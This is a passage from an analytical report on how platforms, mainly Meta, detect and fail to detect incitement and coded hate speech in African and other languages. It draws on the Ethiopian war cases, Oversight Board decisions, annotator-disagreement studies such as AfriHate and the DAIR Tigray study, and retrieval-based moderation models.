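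The best-documented failures to remove incitement in Africa come from Ethiopia. Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. In October 2021, a year into the war, Facebook users posted his name, photograph and workplace and linked him to the TPLF. Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him and urged others to act quickly, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). His son Abrham repeatedly reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead.

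The post gave a man's name, photograph and employer and made an accusation against him, but it contained no call to violence, so a model that looked only for threats would have found little in it. In Bahir Dar in 2021 the accusation was dangerous, and the commenters who urged haste had clearly understood it as a reason to attack him. The man's son had warned Meta. Under the present policy, his complaint and the personal details in the post could have met both halves of the rule on veiled threats.

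Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) collects much more evidence of this kind from interviews and leaked company documents. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru told Amnesty that there were many explicit calls to exterminate people, and even the most explicit stayed online for days after users reported them. Other posts used terms that became codes for Tigrayans during the war, such as "daytime hyena" and "junta". The Ethiopian journalist Zecharias Zelalem said that government activists had used Facebook to make such language normal.

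Some Facebook moderators did recognise these terms. A moderator whom Amnesty calls Taye, who reviewed Ethiopian posts for the contractor Sama, said that he and his colleagues flagged new words used to incite violence against Tigrayans. Their reports went to quality analysts, who passed them to market specialists in Ireland, and an answer could take months. Employing people with local knowledge, who in one view are the only people able to judge coded speech, was not enough here because they had no power to act on what they knew.

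Facebook's software could not make up for the delay. The leaked documents show that in 2020 the company had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia, and that its automatic removal system could not read the local script. Staff wrote that the company had too few moderators for Amharic, the federal government's working language, and that language barriers kept Ethiopians from reporting posts. Facebook had first published its rules in Amharic only that summer, after the murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa set off a wave of mob killings. In 2021, several months into the war, the company put Amharic and Oromo on a priority list for new automated systems. In another internal document from that year, Facebook rated Ethiopia's risk of violence as "dire" and its own capacity to deal with violent and inciting content there as zero out of three.

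By September 2023 Meta could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, the four most widely spoken languages in Ethiopia. Amnesty contrasts those four with the 85 languages spoken in the country, which makes the coverage sound worse than it is. But being able to review posts in a language doesn't show how well Meta finds violations in it. Meta told Amnesty that it had hired more Ethiopians and invested more in automatic detection in 2021, but not how many violations the new staff or the automatic detection caught.

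Not all of Amnesty's examples are clear failures. In July 2021 Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed called Tigray's forces "weeds" and a "cancer" on Facebook. The post was still up in October 2023, after more than 8,000 shares. Amnesty treats it as incitement against Tigrayans because it found that people on the government's side routinely treated Tigrayan civilians and TPLF fighters as one enemy. Taken literally, the post insults an opposing army in wartime, which a rule against ethnic hate speech does not cover. The same problem arises with *Woyane*. Abiy's position as prime minister and the killings then going on are good reasons to accept Amnesty's reading, but they are facts about the speaker and the war, not the wording of the post.

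Amnesty also has a stake, since one of the people suing Meta over the war works for it. But its account of the general pattern has support from a UN-appointed commission of experts, which found in October 2023 that online hate had "stoked community tensions" in Ethiopia and that Facebook had been too slow, with too few staff and too few languages. The commission also said more investigation was needed into how far online speech had contributed to the violence. Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the organization's findings and could not say more because of the lawsuit.

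### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group. Tekle, the Amnesty employee, says false posts calling him a TPLF agent have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The three want the court to stop Facebook's algorithms from recommending harmful content and to make Meta set up a $1.6 billion victims' fund. Their main complaint is that Facebook showed the posts to more people, beyond its moderators' failure to catch them.

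Meta argued that it is not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court refused to strike out the case, holding that it had jurisdiction because moderators in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook posts when the three plaintiffs sued. Sama stopped that work in March 2023. The court also declined to dismiss claims about constitutional rights while the facts were in dispute, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), an analysis from a Columbia University project. The court sent the file to the Chief Justice, who appoints the larger bench such cases need, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, as Amnesty International USA reported.

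The next hearing, on Meta's objections to new evidence that the three wanted to add, was set for 12 November 2026. Nearly four years after they sued, the court had still not considered whether Facebook contributed to the professor's death. Gathimba writes that by then the truce that ended the war in 2022 had collapsed.

South Africa's Competition Commission has also criticised how platforms handle incitement in Africa, though on thinner evidence than the headlines suggested. In its November 2025 report on an inquiry into digital platforms and the news media, it wrote that platforms probably take incitement more seriously in the United States and Europe but "drag their feet in Africa or other developing countries". The Commission said Meta had allegedly changed its algorithms within hours of the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, but had left incitement in Africa and Asia unchecked.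 It attributed this partly to spending, as companies cover fewer languages in poorer countries and have fewer Trusted Partners there to explain local events.

The passage appears in Foxglove's *Meta "drag their feet" on incitement in Africa, says South African regulator* (2025). Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, had given the Commission evidence from Abrham Meareg, so the finding is partly based on the same case that is before the Kenyan court. The Commission's own wording ("likely", "allegedly") is also more cautious than Foxglove's summary. The comparison is still informative because the Capitol riot happened two months into the Tigray war.

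### A bloodied face and two monkey emojis

The posts in Ethiopia stayed up at a time when Facebook had few people who could read them. That shortage cannot explain three later cases in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

In July 2024 a member of La Resistencia, a Peruvian group that has attacked journalists and activists, posted a portrait, probably made with AI, of a well-known human rights defender with blood running down her face. The caption accused NGOs of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protests. A user reported the post three days later, and a human reviewer found nothing wrong with it. Meta's system closed the user's appeal without anyone looking at it. When a Trusted Partner complained, Meta disabled the account because its owner ran several under similar names, and so did not assess the picture.

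The ordinary reviewer could hardly have done better, because Meta does not let ordinary reviewers escalate possible veiled threats to its specialists. But the specialists got it wrong too. After the Board took the case, Meta argued that the picture was a political criticism showing a woman with "blood on her hands", but her hands are not in the picture. Meta also pointed out that she looked calm and was almost smiling, but that was because somebody had drawn the blood onto a professional portrait that was publicly available online. The Board unanimously called the post a veiled threat. Meta said it had skipped the fuller investigation, which includes calls to outside experts, because the account was already gone.

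The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) describes two posts from May 2025. Both cases concern hate speech, although one comes close to incitement. In Brazil, a user posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey, labelled the men Barcelona and Real Madrid, added text about boys rising in Brazilian football, and captioned it with a monkey emoji. In Ireland, a user commented on a video about a racist incident that they wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to fun in the street with all the monkeys, writing the emoji in place of "monkeys". The Board found that the Irish comment encouraged others to harass Black people as the teenagers in the video had done.

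Meta's classifier cleared the Brazilian post. It took no action on the Irish comment because it could not identify its language as English with enough confidence. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta's system gave neither a high enough priority for human review. Reviewers examined both after the people who had reported them appealed, and left both up. A fault in Meta's tools had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta also blamed ambiguous context, incomplete review and reviewers who misapplied its guidance on emojis, although that guidance lists the monkey emoji as a possible comparison of people to animals.

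Meta told the Board that its classifiers concentrate on explicit hate speech to avoid wrongful removals. That choice is defensible, but it makes the classifiers more likely to miss coded posts. Meta had also begun to use language models to recheck posts that its other systems had marked for removal. This check can keep a lawful post like the *tugeges* comment from being removed, but it cannot catch a post that the classifier has already let through. No language model reviewed either of the emoji posts. All the Board cases described here predate Meta's 2026 move to rely mainly on language models.

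### A lawful post that nobody reviewed

A case from the Philippines had the right outcome for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 a Facebook user posted a family photograph of the congressman Elizaldy Salcedo Co and asked how his children came to own a Gulfstream jet. The caption included "This is the price, Zaldy. Your family." and ended with a Tagalog sentence that Meta translated as "We will hunt [you] down". Linguists who advised the Board said it literally means "We will not let you live a quiet life" and is best understood as "We will not leave you alone", a promise to keep exposing him.

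According to the Oversight Board's *Corruption Claims Involving Politician’s Children*, two classifiers flagged the post on the first day. One looks for viral posts that may break the rule on violence and incitement, and the other for viral posts that may involve harm to young people. Both sent the post for human review, but it ranked too low for anyone to open it. It went on to receive 1.7 million views.

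Leaving the post up was correct, as the Board later confirmed, but Meta had not made a decision to leave it up. A real threat ranked as low would have stayed up just as long. A reviewer who opened the post and relied on the translation might well have removed it, since Meta's internal guidance treats hunting as a method of violence when the context shows an aim to hurt someone. This weakens the case for triage, because a model that sorts posts is useful only if someone reads the posts it queues, with a decent translation.

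Meta consulted local experts about the post only after a contact at the Philippine House of Representatives complained, and the experts saw no threat. Meta said that politicians sometimes press it to take down such posts, particularly those that mention their families, though it does not count these requests. Abrham Meareg reported posts about his father through the ordinary form and did not get a similar expert review in time.

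### Machine, rule or reviewer

The table sets out what each part of the system did in seven of these cases.

| Case | Software | Reviewers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tugeges* comment, Kenya | Removed it, as configured | Upheld the removal, as instructed | Wrong: banned a political insult as a slur |
| Prayer against officials, Pakistan | Role unknown | Relied on a bad translation, if a person decided | Unclear about rhetorical threats |
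| Posts naming Meareg Amare, Ethiopia | Little or none for local languages | Took no action in time | Slow to absorb new terms |
| Bloodied portrait, Peru | Closed the appeal | Ordinary reviewer and specialists both misread it | Kept ordinary reviewers from escalating |
| Monkey film clip, Brazil | Cleared it | One could not read it; others passed it on appeal | Sound |
| Monkey comment, Ireland | Could not identify English | Passed it on appeal | Sound |
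| Corruption post, Philippines | Flagged a lawful post twice | Did not look until a complaint came from parliament | Sound, but the guidance on "hunting" was a risk |

A better model would probably have helped most with the two emoji posts, whose meaning is clear to anyone who reads the whole post and knows the insult. It would have made no difference to the *tugeges* comment as long as the word was on the list. In Ethiopia, a good model might have found the explicit calls for killing, but someone would still have had to tell it about new terms faster than Meta's staff in Ireland answered moderators in Nairobi.

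Human reviewers also did poorly in these cases, confirming the mistake in Kenya, Peru, Brazil and Ireland. Those who reached the right answer were usually people who knew the place and had time to think, such as the Board's linguists or the local experts whom Meta consulted on the Philippine post. Ordinary reviewers lack the time, and they also lack the authority under the rule on veiled threats. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how well local reviewers would do if a platform gave them both.

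### Why the Board's cases give no error rate

The Board's decisions show how errors happen but not how often, because the Board hears only a small, selected set of cases. Normally, a user who has posted or reported something appeals to Meta, loses, and appeals again to the Board, which picks a few cases that raise issues it wants to address. Meta refers a few others itself, as it did with the Philippine post. People who do not know that they can appeal, or cannot do so in their own language, are missing from the appeals the Board chooses from.

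The four rhetorical threats are an extreme example. The Board publishes this kind of summary decision only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so all four were bound to be errors. They don't show how many such posts Meta wrongly removed that summer.

Measuring the error rate would require competent people to judge random samples of both removed posts and posts left up. Tonneau and colleagues came close to this for hate speech on Twitter, where most hateful tweets were still online five months later. Meta does not record how many posts it reviews for veiled threats. After the Peruvian case, the Board therefore asked Meta to assess each year both the threats it misses and the political speech it wrongly removes. Meta replied that measuring accuracy is "challenging" when each judgment depends on regional and historical circumstances, and offered to examine samples of the posts that its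 staff escalate as possible veiled threats. Those samples could show whether the specialists judge well, but they would not include threats that an ordinary reviewer allowed and nobody escalated.

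## Whether local annotators can supply the right answer

Measuring a platform's errors requires someone to judge what the right decisions would have been. For coded speech, people who know the local context are the obvious choice, but they often disagree with one another.

### Seven experts and 340 posts

The most detailed study of such disagreement is *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025), by researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities. They used keywords to collect 5.5 million Twitter posts about the Tigray war. Seven experts, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, spent four months labelling 340 of the posts. Between them, the experts knew Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English.

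*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) says the researchers based their codebook on X's rules about hateful conduct, violent speech, harassment, violent groups and the glorification of violence. The labels therefore mix hate speech with incitement, and some of the posts were neither. One used the hashtag #FakeAxumMassacre to deny a massacre that survivors had described and several organisations had corroborated. The study's main figures cover all these posts together, so they don't show how often experts agree about incitement.

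The experts disagreed on 71% of the posts at first and still disagreed on 40% after five rounds of discussion. The 71% may overstate how much they differed. If all seven labelled every post and a single dissent counted as disagreement, each expert could have given the group's usual answer 84% of the time and they would still have been unanimous on only 29% of posts.

The discussions come close to testing whether readers agree once they all have the same facts. They settled a little under half of the original disputes. However, people in a meeting pressure each other as well as share facts. Iyer reports that one expert sometimes convinced all the others, perhaps because that expert knew something the rest did not, or only because he or she argued well. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it cannot show how many posts people without this expertise would have misjudged.

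### Which knowledge helped

One post said, in Amharic, "Clean the cockroaches". Readers had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches to recognise it as a call for violence against them. One expert who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout did not recognise the phrase, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*. Another, who lived abroad and had spent the war archiving harmful posts, recognised it quickly. Time spent on the platforms can matter more than living in the region for understanding coded speech online.

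Journalists were better than activists at spotting misinformation, while people who had worked with the affected communities were better at spotting slurs against them. Dialect and slang also affected labelling, because the same word can have different connotations among speakers of one language. The experts disagreed on how to label a post containing *Woyane*, and only when they discussed why did they find out that they understood the word differently.

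In the essay *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, Ali (2026), the study's first author, groups the useful skills into eight kinds, including teamwork and familiarity with particular networks. No single reviewer is likely to have all of them, so hiring one good person for each language may not solve the problem.

### What platforms ask of their moderators

The researchers also interviewed 15 people who had moderated posts from African countries for a large platform, through an outsourcing company the study calls OutModeration. Iyer describes them as former moderators and Ali as current ones. The moderators said the company hired mainly for language skills but, because it was short of staff, often assigned people to languages or dialects they did not know. It tested cultural awareness with questions about public figures and current affairs. The researchers note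 that anyone could answer these with an internet search.

Once hired, moderators had to memorise the policy document and apply it under tight time limits. "We turn [moderators] into robots," a quality analyst told the researchers. Moderators whose accuracy fell below the standard twice in a row faced penalties, and the platform's representatives usually had the final say on what was accurate. A moderator who recognised a new code word and acted on it before the policy changed would therefore lose points for a correct decision. The study recommends removing these penalties and holding regular meetings where moderators can disagree without fear. X, whose rules the experts had worked from, did not respond to an invitation to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms “failed to adequately moderate genocidal content” during Tigray war*.

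### Majority votes and ethnic majorities

OutModeration settled disagreements by majority vote. The DAIR team tried this on its own experts' labels, and 51% of the majority labels differed from those the experts had reached through discussion. Even if the 51% covers only the posts the experts first disagreed on, voting would have changed the labels of more than a third of all the posts.

Majority voting works well when reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But suppose a phrase sounds ordinary to four of them, and the fifth knows it as a threat against her own people. The four will make the same mistake and outvote her on every post that contains the phrase, and hiring more reviewers like them will make the wrong answer look more certain.

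Tigray has about 6% of Ethiopia's population, according to Ali. If a company picked panels of five reviewers at random from the whole country, nearly three out of four panels would have nobody from Tigray, and only about one in 500 would have a Tigrayan majority. The moderators in the study said that the larger ethnic or gender group always won the vote, whether or not it was right.

A panel made up only of Tigrayans could make the opposite mistake and read harsh criticism of the TPLF as an attack on their people. Discussion has an advantage over both panels because the person in the minority can explain her view and the others can check what she says. It helps less when everyone already knows the relevant facts. The experts struggled, for example, to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising. They could all know that Abiy Ahmed had called Tigray's forces "weeds", and who his audience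 was, and still disagree about whether a metaphor for an army dehumanises a people.

The codebook caused further disagreement. Some experts thought its rules left out new dehumanising words, so they had to choose between applying the rules as written and relying on what they knew, and others could reasonably have chosen differently. As with *Dubul' ibhunu*, someone first needs to decide which question the experts are answering.

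The experts may also have shared assumptions that no discussion among them would reveal. DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content* calls the war a genocide and cites a NewLines Institute report that found a "reasonable basis to believe" that Ethiopian and Eritrean forces committed one. The Ethiopian government rejects the charge. A group of government supporters with equally good Amharic and Tigrinya might have agreed on different labels. Agreement within a group cannot show which group is right. The two sets of labels need not be equally good, though, because others can check what the experts know about how the government used "cockroaches".

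### Agreement in 15 languages

Muhammad and colleagues needed many labels for AfriHate, their collection of tweets in 15 African languages. The usual crowdsourcing sites have few workers who speak these languages, so the team recruited native speakers, trained them and gave them written guidelines. Three or four people labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the team used the majority label. A lead for each language, also a native speaker, checked the quality of the labels. The labels cover hate speech and abuse but not incitement.

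The team measured annotator agreement with a score that allows for luck. With three labels to choose from, two people labelling at random would match a third of the time, so the score is

(share of matching pairs − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The last column below reverses the formula to show how often two annotators gave a tweet the same label.

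| Language | Annotators | Tweets preselected by native speakers | Agreement score | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | Yes | 0.81 | 87% |
| Zulu | 3 | Yes | 0.81 | 87% |
| Igbo | 6 | Yes | 0.80 | 87% |
| Hausa | 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 83% |
| Twi | 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 83% |
| Algerian Arabic | 7 | No | 0.68 | 79% |
| Yoruba | 4 | No | 0.68 | 79% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | Yes | 0.65 | 77% |
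| Amharic | 11 | No | 0.63 | 75% |
| Oromo | 9 | No | 0.63 | 75% |
| Xhosa | 3 | Yes | 0.62 | 75% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | Yes | 0.61 | 74% |
| Swahili | 5 | No | 0.55 | 70% |
| Somali | 7 | No | 0.46 | 64% |
| Tigrinya | 8 | No | 0.46 | 64% |

Some of the differences come from how the team chose the tweets. In eight languages, native speakers first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, because early samples contained too few. This probably removed many doubtful tweets. The average score is 0.73 in those eight languages and 0.58 in the other seven.

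Most hateful tweets in Tigrinya have a political target, and most in Kinyarwanda are political too. Kinyarwanda still has one of the two highest scores, so politics may not explain the low score in Tigrinya. Native speakers collected the Kinyarwanda tweets by hand, partly from public figures known for hateful posts.

The Tigrinya result is close to the DAIR study's. If each DAIR expert gave the group's usual answer 84% of the time, two of them would agree on about 70% of posts. In AfriHate, 64% of pairs agreed. The two projects used different annotators and different rules, and both suggest that people who know Tigrinya well disagree about roughly one such post in three.

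Annotators can reach high agreement in Ethiopian languages. In *From Detection to Counterspeech*, Chala (2026) had two coders label 951 Amharic and Oromo posts as hate speech, counterspeech (replies that challenge hate speech) or neutral, and their agreement was 0.97 on a similar scale. But the final set has only 838 posts, because Chala dropped those that did not fit a choice between hate and not hate.

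### Fact-checkers as annotators

Researchers can also recruit annotators who already monitor harmful posts for a living. AI4Dignity, a project that the anthropologist Sahana Udupa led at LMU Munich, worked with fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The fact-checkers chose the passages themselves, so the collection reflected what they were seeing and did not depend on researchers' search terms. They sorted about 20,000 passages into derogatory speech, exclusionary speech and dangerous speech. Dangerous speech, which has a reasonable chance of setting off violence against a group, is closer to incitement than most labels in this field.

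In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis and colleagues (2022) found low agreement when other fact-checkers from the same country labelled the passages. They also found that models trained on one country's posts generally did not work on another's. The second finding supports using local labels, though each country would then need its own.

Fact-checkers are not ideal judges of incitement. Chala notes that they deal with claims that can be true or false, so a hateful post that claims nothing often falls outside their work. "Clean the cockroaches," for example, makes no claim to check. The DAIR study's finding that journalists did best on misinformation also supports this.

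### What training on local labels gains

The clearest gain in detecting hate speech comes from Chala's study. Perspective, Google's abuse-scoring service, supports neither Amharic nor Oromo. Even with human translations into English, it caught only 11% of the hateful Amharic posts that it scored. A model that Chala trained on AfriHate's Amharic tweets caught 64%, and 91% of the posts it flagged were hateful, though most posts in the collection were hateful.

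The same model caught only 17% of the hateful Oromo posts. Chala attributes this to a lack of Oromo data in AfriHate, but the collection has more than 3,500 Oromo tweets for training. The result shows that Amharic labels do not carry over to Oromo, and a model trained on the Oromo tweets might have done much better. An older Amharic classifier also did worse on new material. Its reported F1 was 92 out of 100 on data like its training set, but it scored 68 on Chala's posts.

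Labels from local annotators did not stop the model from flagging people who answer hate speech. Of the 20 Amharic posts it wrongly flagged, 17 were counterspeech. Volunteers told Chala that they already avoid certain phrases when discussing hate speech because they expect the software to misclassify them.

The largest recent project, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026), covers requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, so it does not measure hate speech or incitement on a platform. The researchers used a language model to invent situations set in particular African countries and write safe and unsafe requests for each one. They translated these into ten African languages with Google's software, and native speakers corrected the translations. Three annotators per language then labelled each request as safe or unsafe and gave it one of ten risk categories.

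The annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first of these tasks, with an average score of 0.985, partly because each request had been written to be plainly safe or plainly unsafe. The team also told annotators when agreement in their language was low and asked them to review their work, without saying which labels were in dispute. Annotators who are told this may correct real mistakes, but they may also move towards the answers they expect their colleagues to give.

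Native speakers did not always know about their own country either. Some rejected invented situations as implausible, but Azime and colleagues then found Facebook posts and articles showing that such things had happened. As with the expert who did not recognise "cockroaches", written sources contained information that a resident lacked.

Training on the data helped some models a lot. For Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual language model, the F1 score for telling safe from unsafe requests in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The team also trained a 270-million-parameter classifier that performed about as well as guard models roughly 30 times its size.

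It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from local people's judgement. The training data for Tiny Aya Earth had 46,306 examples, but the part that native speakers checked contains only about 9,600 requests in African languages, plus their English versions. The rest includes unchecked English text that a model generated for 40 countries. Azime and colleagues leave a comparison of the two parts to later work. Another open model, which its developers had adapted to African languages with more ordinary text, scored 90.6 without any of this training.

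Training also teaches a model a view of what is acceptable. One example asks for a fiery speech in which opposition leaders in Togo accuse the United States of plotting a coup. It is labeled unsafe, as political manipulation, and the model learns to refuse. The checked part does not cover Togo, so a Togolese annotator probably never saw the example. A platform that trained a moderation model on similar examples might teach it to remove opposition speeches.

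### Cost, loyalty, trauma and the state

Careful labelling is slow. The seven experts in the Tigray study labelled 55 posts a week each, which kept the work under an hour. If a platform's software flagged 1,090 posts a week, as in the earlier triage example, the platform would need about 20 such people to read each post once and 60 to read each one three times, not counting meetings. Ali argues that platforms spend less on safety where advertising earns less, so African countries are the least likely to get such teams.

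Local people could instead label a sample of posts and leave most of the work to software. Three labels each on 10,000 posts would take about 500 hours at a minute a post, which is cheap for a company of Meta's size. The sample would have to come from flagged posts, since random ones contain almost no incitement, and it would need replacing as the codes changed. Platforms don't pay for much of the work local people do now. Chala interviewed 20 people who check facts and answer hate speech in Ethiopia, mostly as volunteers. One who lives abroad described paying for the work with other jobs and grants.

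Annotators may also favour their own side. Chala's interviewees described rival groups who report each other's posts to get them removed, and said that a post doing well would suddenly attract many reports. "People use platform rules as weapons in political conflict," one of them said. A model trained on such reports would learn which side was better organised. Outsiders aren't neutral either, because someone who doesn't know a code will leave up the posts that use it. Mixed panels that record their reasons at least let others see where loyalty may have affected a label. Muhammad and colleagues publish every annotator's label for AfriHate as well as the majority's.

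The work can do lasting harm to the people who do it. Ali also led a survey of 134 current and former moderators across Africa, published under his full name as *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It found severe or moderate-to-severe distress in 55% of them, and higher average distress than among moderators in Europe and Asia. The figure was 78% for Meta's moderators and 47% for TikTok's. Part of that gap may come from the sample, because former moderators were more distressed than current ones, and all the Meta moderators had left the job while more than half of TikTok's still had it. The team recruited through moderators' online groups, which may have attracted people with worse experiences.

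In interviews, 15 of these moderators described expired work permits, poor pay and unhelpful counselling as well as horrible material. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024), a report by a former Facebook moderator hired in March 2021, links the job to drug dependency and mental illness. The research projects show that some of the harm is avoidable. AfriHate's annotators could stop whenever they wanted, and the Tigray experts worked an hour a week, while commercial moderators often work eight to ten hours a day. These limits make the work safer but require more people.

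State pressure is the hardest of these problems to solve. Labelling a prime minister's post as incitement is riskier for an annotator in Addis Ababa than for one in Dublin. Chala cites research in which Ethiopian fact-checkers said that authoritarian constraints and unstable foreign funding limited their work, and gives the interviewees pseudonyms. Azime and colleagues thank their annotators by name. This is harmless when the annotators work on invented requests to a chatbot, but could be dangerous if they were judging real politicians.

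A platform could keep annotators anonymous or hire people abroad, like the archivist who recognised "Clean the cockroaches". But anonymity makes it harder for outsiders to check an annotator's loyalties, and people who left a country long ago may have missed changes in the way people there speak. The platform could reduce both problems, though not remove them, by hiring both residents and emigrants and storing their names securely.

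### Scoring a model against contested labels

When researchers report that a model is right on 85% of posts, they mean that it agreed with a particular group of people who settled their disagreements in a particular way. Going by the Tigray figures, a model that matched the experts' majority vote on every post would be marked wrong on at least a third of the posts, and perhaps half, if researchers scored it against the labels the same experts reached by discussion.

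AfriHate's best classifier scored 85 out of 100 on hateful Tigrinya tweets. It learned to predict the annotators' majority label, but pairs of annotators agreed on only 64% of tweets. The classifier may predict that label better than any single annotator could and still repeat every mistake that most of them share.

Leaving out the posts that annotators disagree on makes scores look better but also removes much of the coded speech. *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement* (2025), a study of hate speech labels, argues against discarding these posts and finds that they can improve a model if researchers treat them with care.

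Researchers could score models separately on posts where annotators agreed and posts where they did not. Where annotators agreed, a miss is a real error. Where they disagreed, researchers could check whether the model's answers match one group's labels more than another's, for instance those of Tigrayan annotators more than Amhara ones. AfriHate's individual labels would allow part of this analysis for hate speech, but a platform would also need to know the annotators' backgrounds, which some would have good reason to hide. A model could also learn to predict how annotators will split. For a post about finishing the *Woyane*, a forecast that half of informed readers would see a call to kill would be more informative to a reviewer than a hate speech score of 0.5, which could equally mean that the model failed to interpret the sentence.

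## Whether a model can be given the missing context

A platform can use local people's knowledge without having them label every post. They can write down once what a word means and whom it insults, and software can give that note to a model whenever the word appears. Several groups have tested this since 2025, nearly always on insults or hate speech and never on incitement in an African language.

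### How retrieval works

A platform first builds a store of documents that explain local speech, such as glossary entries, news reports and past rulings. Software splits them into short passages, which can separate a definition from its caveat. It then converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The store doesn't help with a word that nobody has documented. A wrong entry can do more harm than a missing one, because the model will read it with every post that contains the word.

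When a post arrives, software compares its words and its embedding with the passages and keeps the closest few. Word matching misses variants, so a search for *tugeges* may not find an entry filed under the singular, *kagege*. A search limited to one language can also miss the entry, since Meta listed this Kikuyu word for its Swahili markets. Embeddings can bridge some of these gaps, but they are less reliable in languages with little text online. Some posts, like Buhari's remark about people "misbehaving today", contain no unusual word to look up.

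Software then puts the post, the passages and the written policy into one prompt. If the policy is long, the software may need to search it too. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) describe a system that stores a detailed hate speech policy and gives the model only the sections most similar to the post. They warn that the system will misjudge posts if the policy has gaps or the search picks the wrong sections. The wording of the policy also matters. In experiments reported in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), a more detailed definition of hate speech sometimes reduced misses and sometimes reduced false alarms.

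Finally, the model returns a label with its reasons, which a reviewer can check against the passages. The model may still ignore a passage or apply it to a harmless use of the word. Developers also have to choose how much weight the model gives the documents relative to its training. Willats and colleagues use a model that its developers tuned to follow the documents. This makes its verdicts easy to trace, but the model will also repeat any mistakes in the documents.

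Losses at each step compound. In a made-up example, if the store covers 80% of the codes in use, the search finds the right entry 90% of the time, and the model applies it correctly 90% of the time, the added context works as intended for only about 65% of coded posts (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### The *tugeges* comment judged twice

The comment in the example below is real. It dates from February 2025 and mocks Rigathi Gachagua's supporters as *tugeges*. The definition of a slur comes from Meta's page on the case. The glossary uses Meta's translation of *tugeges*, but its other entries and the model's answers are invented.

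| Step | With the entry of January 2024 | With the entry updated in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry that the search finds | *Tugeges*: "retarded Kikuyu". Ethnic slur. | *Tugeges*, singular *kagege*: people who gape in confusion. In 2022, an insult for some Kikuyu voters. Now used for blind followers of any politician. Not a slur in itself. |
| Written policy | Remove slurs, "words that inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" over a protected characteristic. | The same |
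| Hate speech | Yes, remove | No, leave up |
| Reason | The comment uses an ethnic slur for Gachagua's supporters. | The comment mocks people for their political loyalty. |
| Incitement | No, it urges nobody to do anything. | No, for the same reason. |

The model applies the rule correctly both times, so the change in verdict comes only from the entry. Anyone who judged the comment in February 2025 would have had the older entry, so retrieval would have repeated Meta's mistake and added a plausible reason for it. A model that used what it had learned about Kenyan politics in training might have treated the entry as doubtful, but only if its developers had allowed it to.

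The newer entry could cause the opposite error. Take another invented post: "Chase the *tugeges* out of Nakuru before the vote." Nakuru is a city in the Rift Valley. A model told that the word means blind followers might read the post as a boast about winning the election. Residents might read it as a call to expel their Kikuyu neighbours, which would be incitement. A better entry would give both senses, with an example of each and the places where people use them.

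### Tests with and without the added context

Context helps models most when they don't know a word at all. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the slang of two English-language forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. They gave Meta's language model Llama 3.3 a post containing "going ER", and it interpreted the phrase as extreme distress. On Incels, the phrase means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger.

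The researchers then had Llama 3.3 define words from the forums, and experts marked the definitions. For Incels, 44.7% were correct when the prompt contained little more than the word. With a description of the forum and ten posts that used the word, but no glossary entry, 90.3% were correct. Example posts helped less when models had to decide whether a word was forum slang. With them, most models recognised more of the slang but also mistook more ordinary words for it. Both tasks test the understanding of words, not the detection of hate speech or incitement.

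In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5 7B, to pick out a suspicious term in a sentence, search for it online and judge the sentence from the results. The terms look harmless but have acquired an abusive or illicit sense, like "Android" for people the speaker considers low-grade. The test covers personal insults, sex and crime, so it is much broader than hate speech, and it does not measure incitement.

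| System | Harmful sentences detected, out of 490 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B as released | 62.1% |
| The same model after training, without search | 87.6% |
| The same model after training, with search | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger Google model, without search | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training. Search added about five points overall, with a gain of nine points for terms unfamiliar to the original model and only one for familiar ones. The larger model did nearly as well without search, so search may matter less as models improve, except for codes that appear after a model's training ends.

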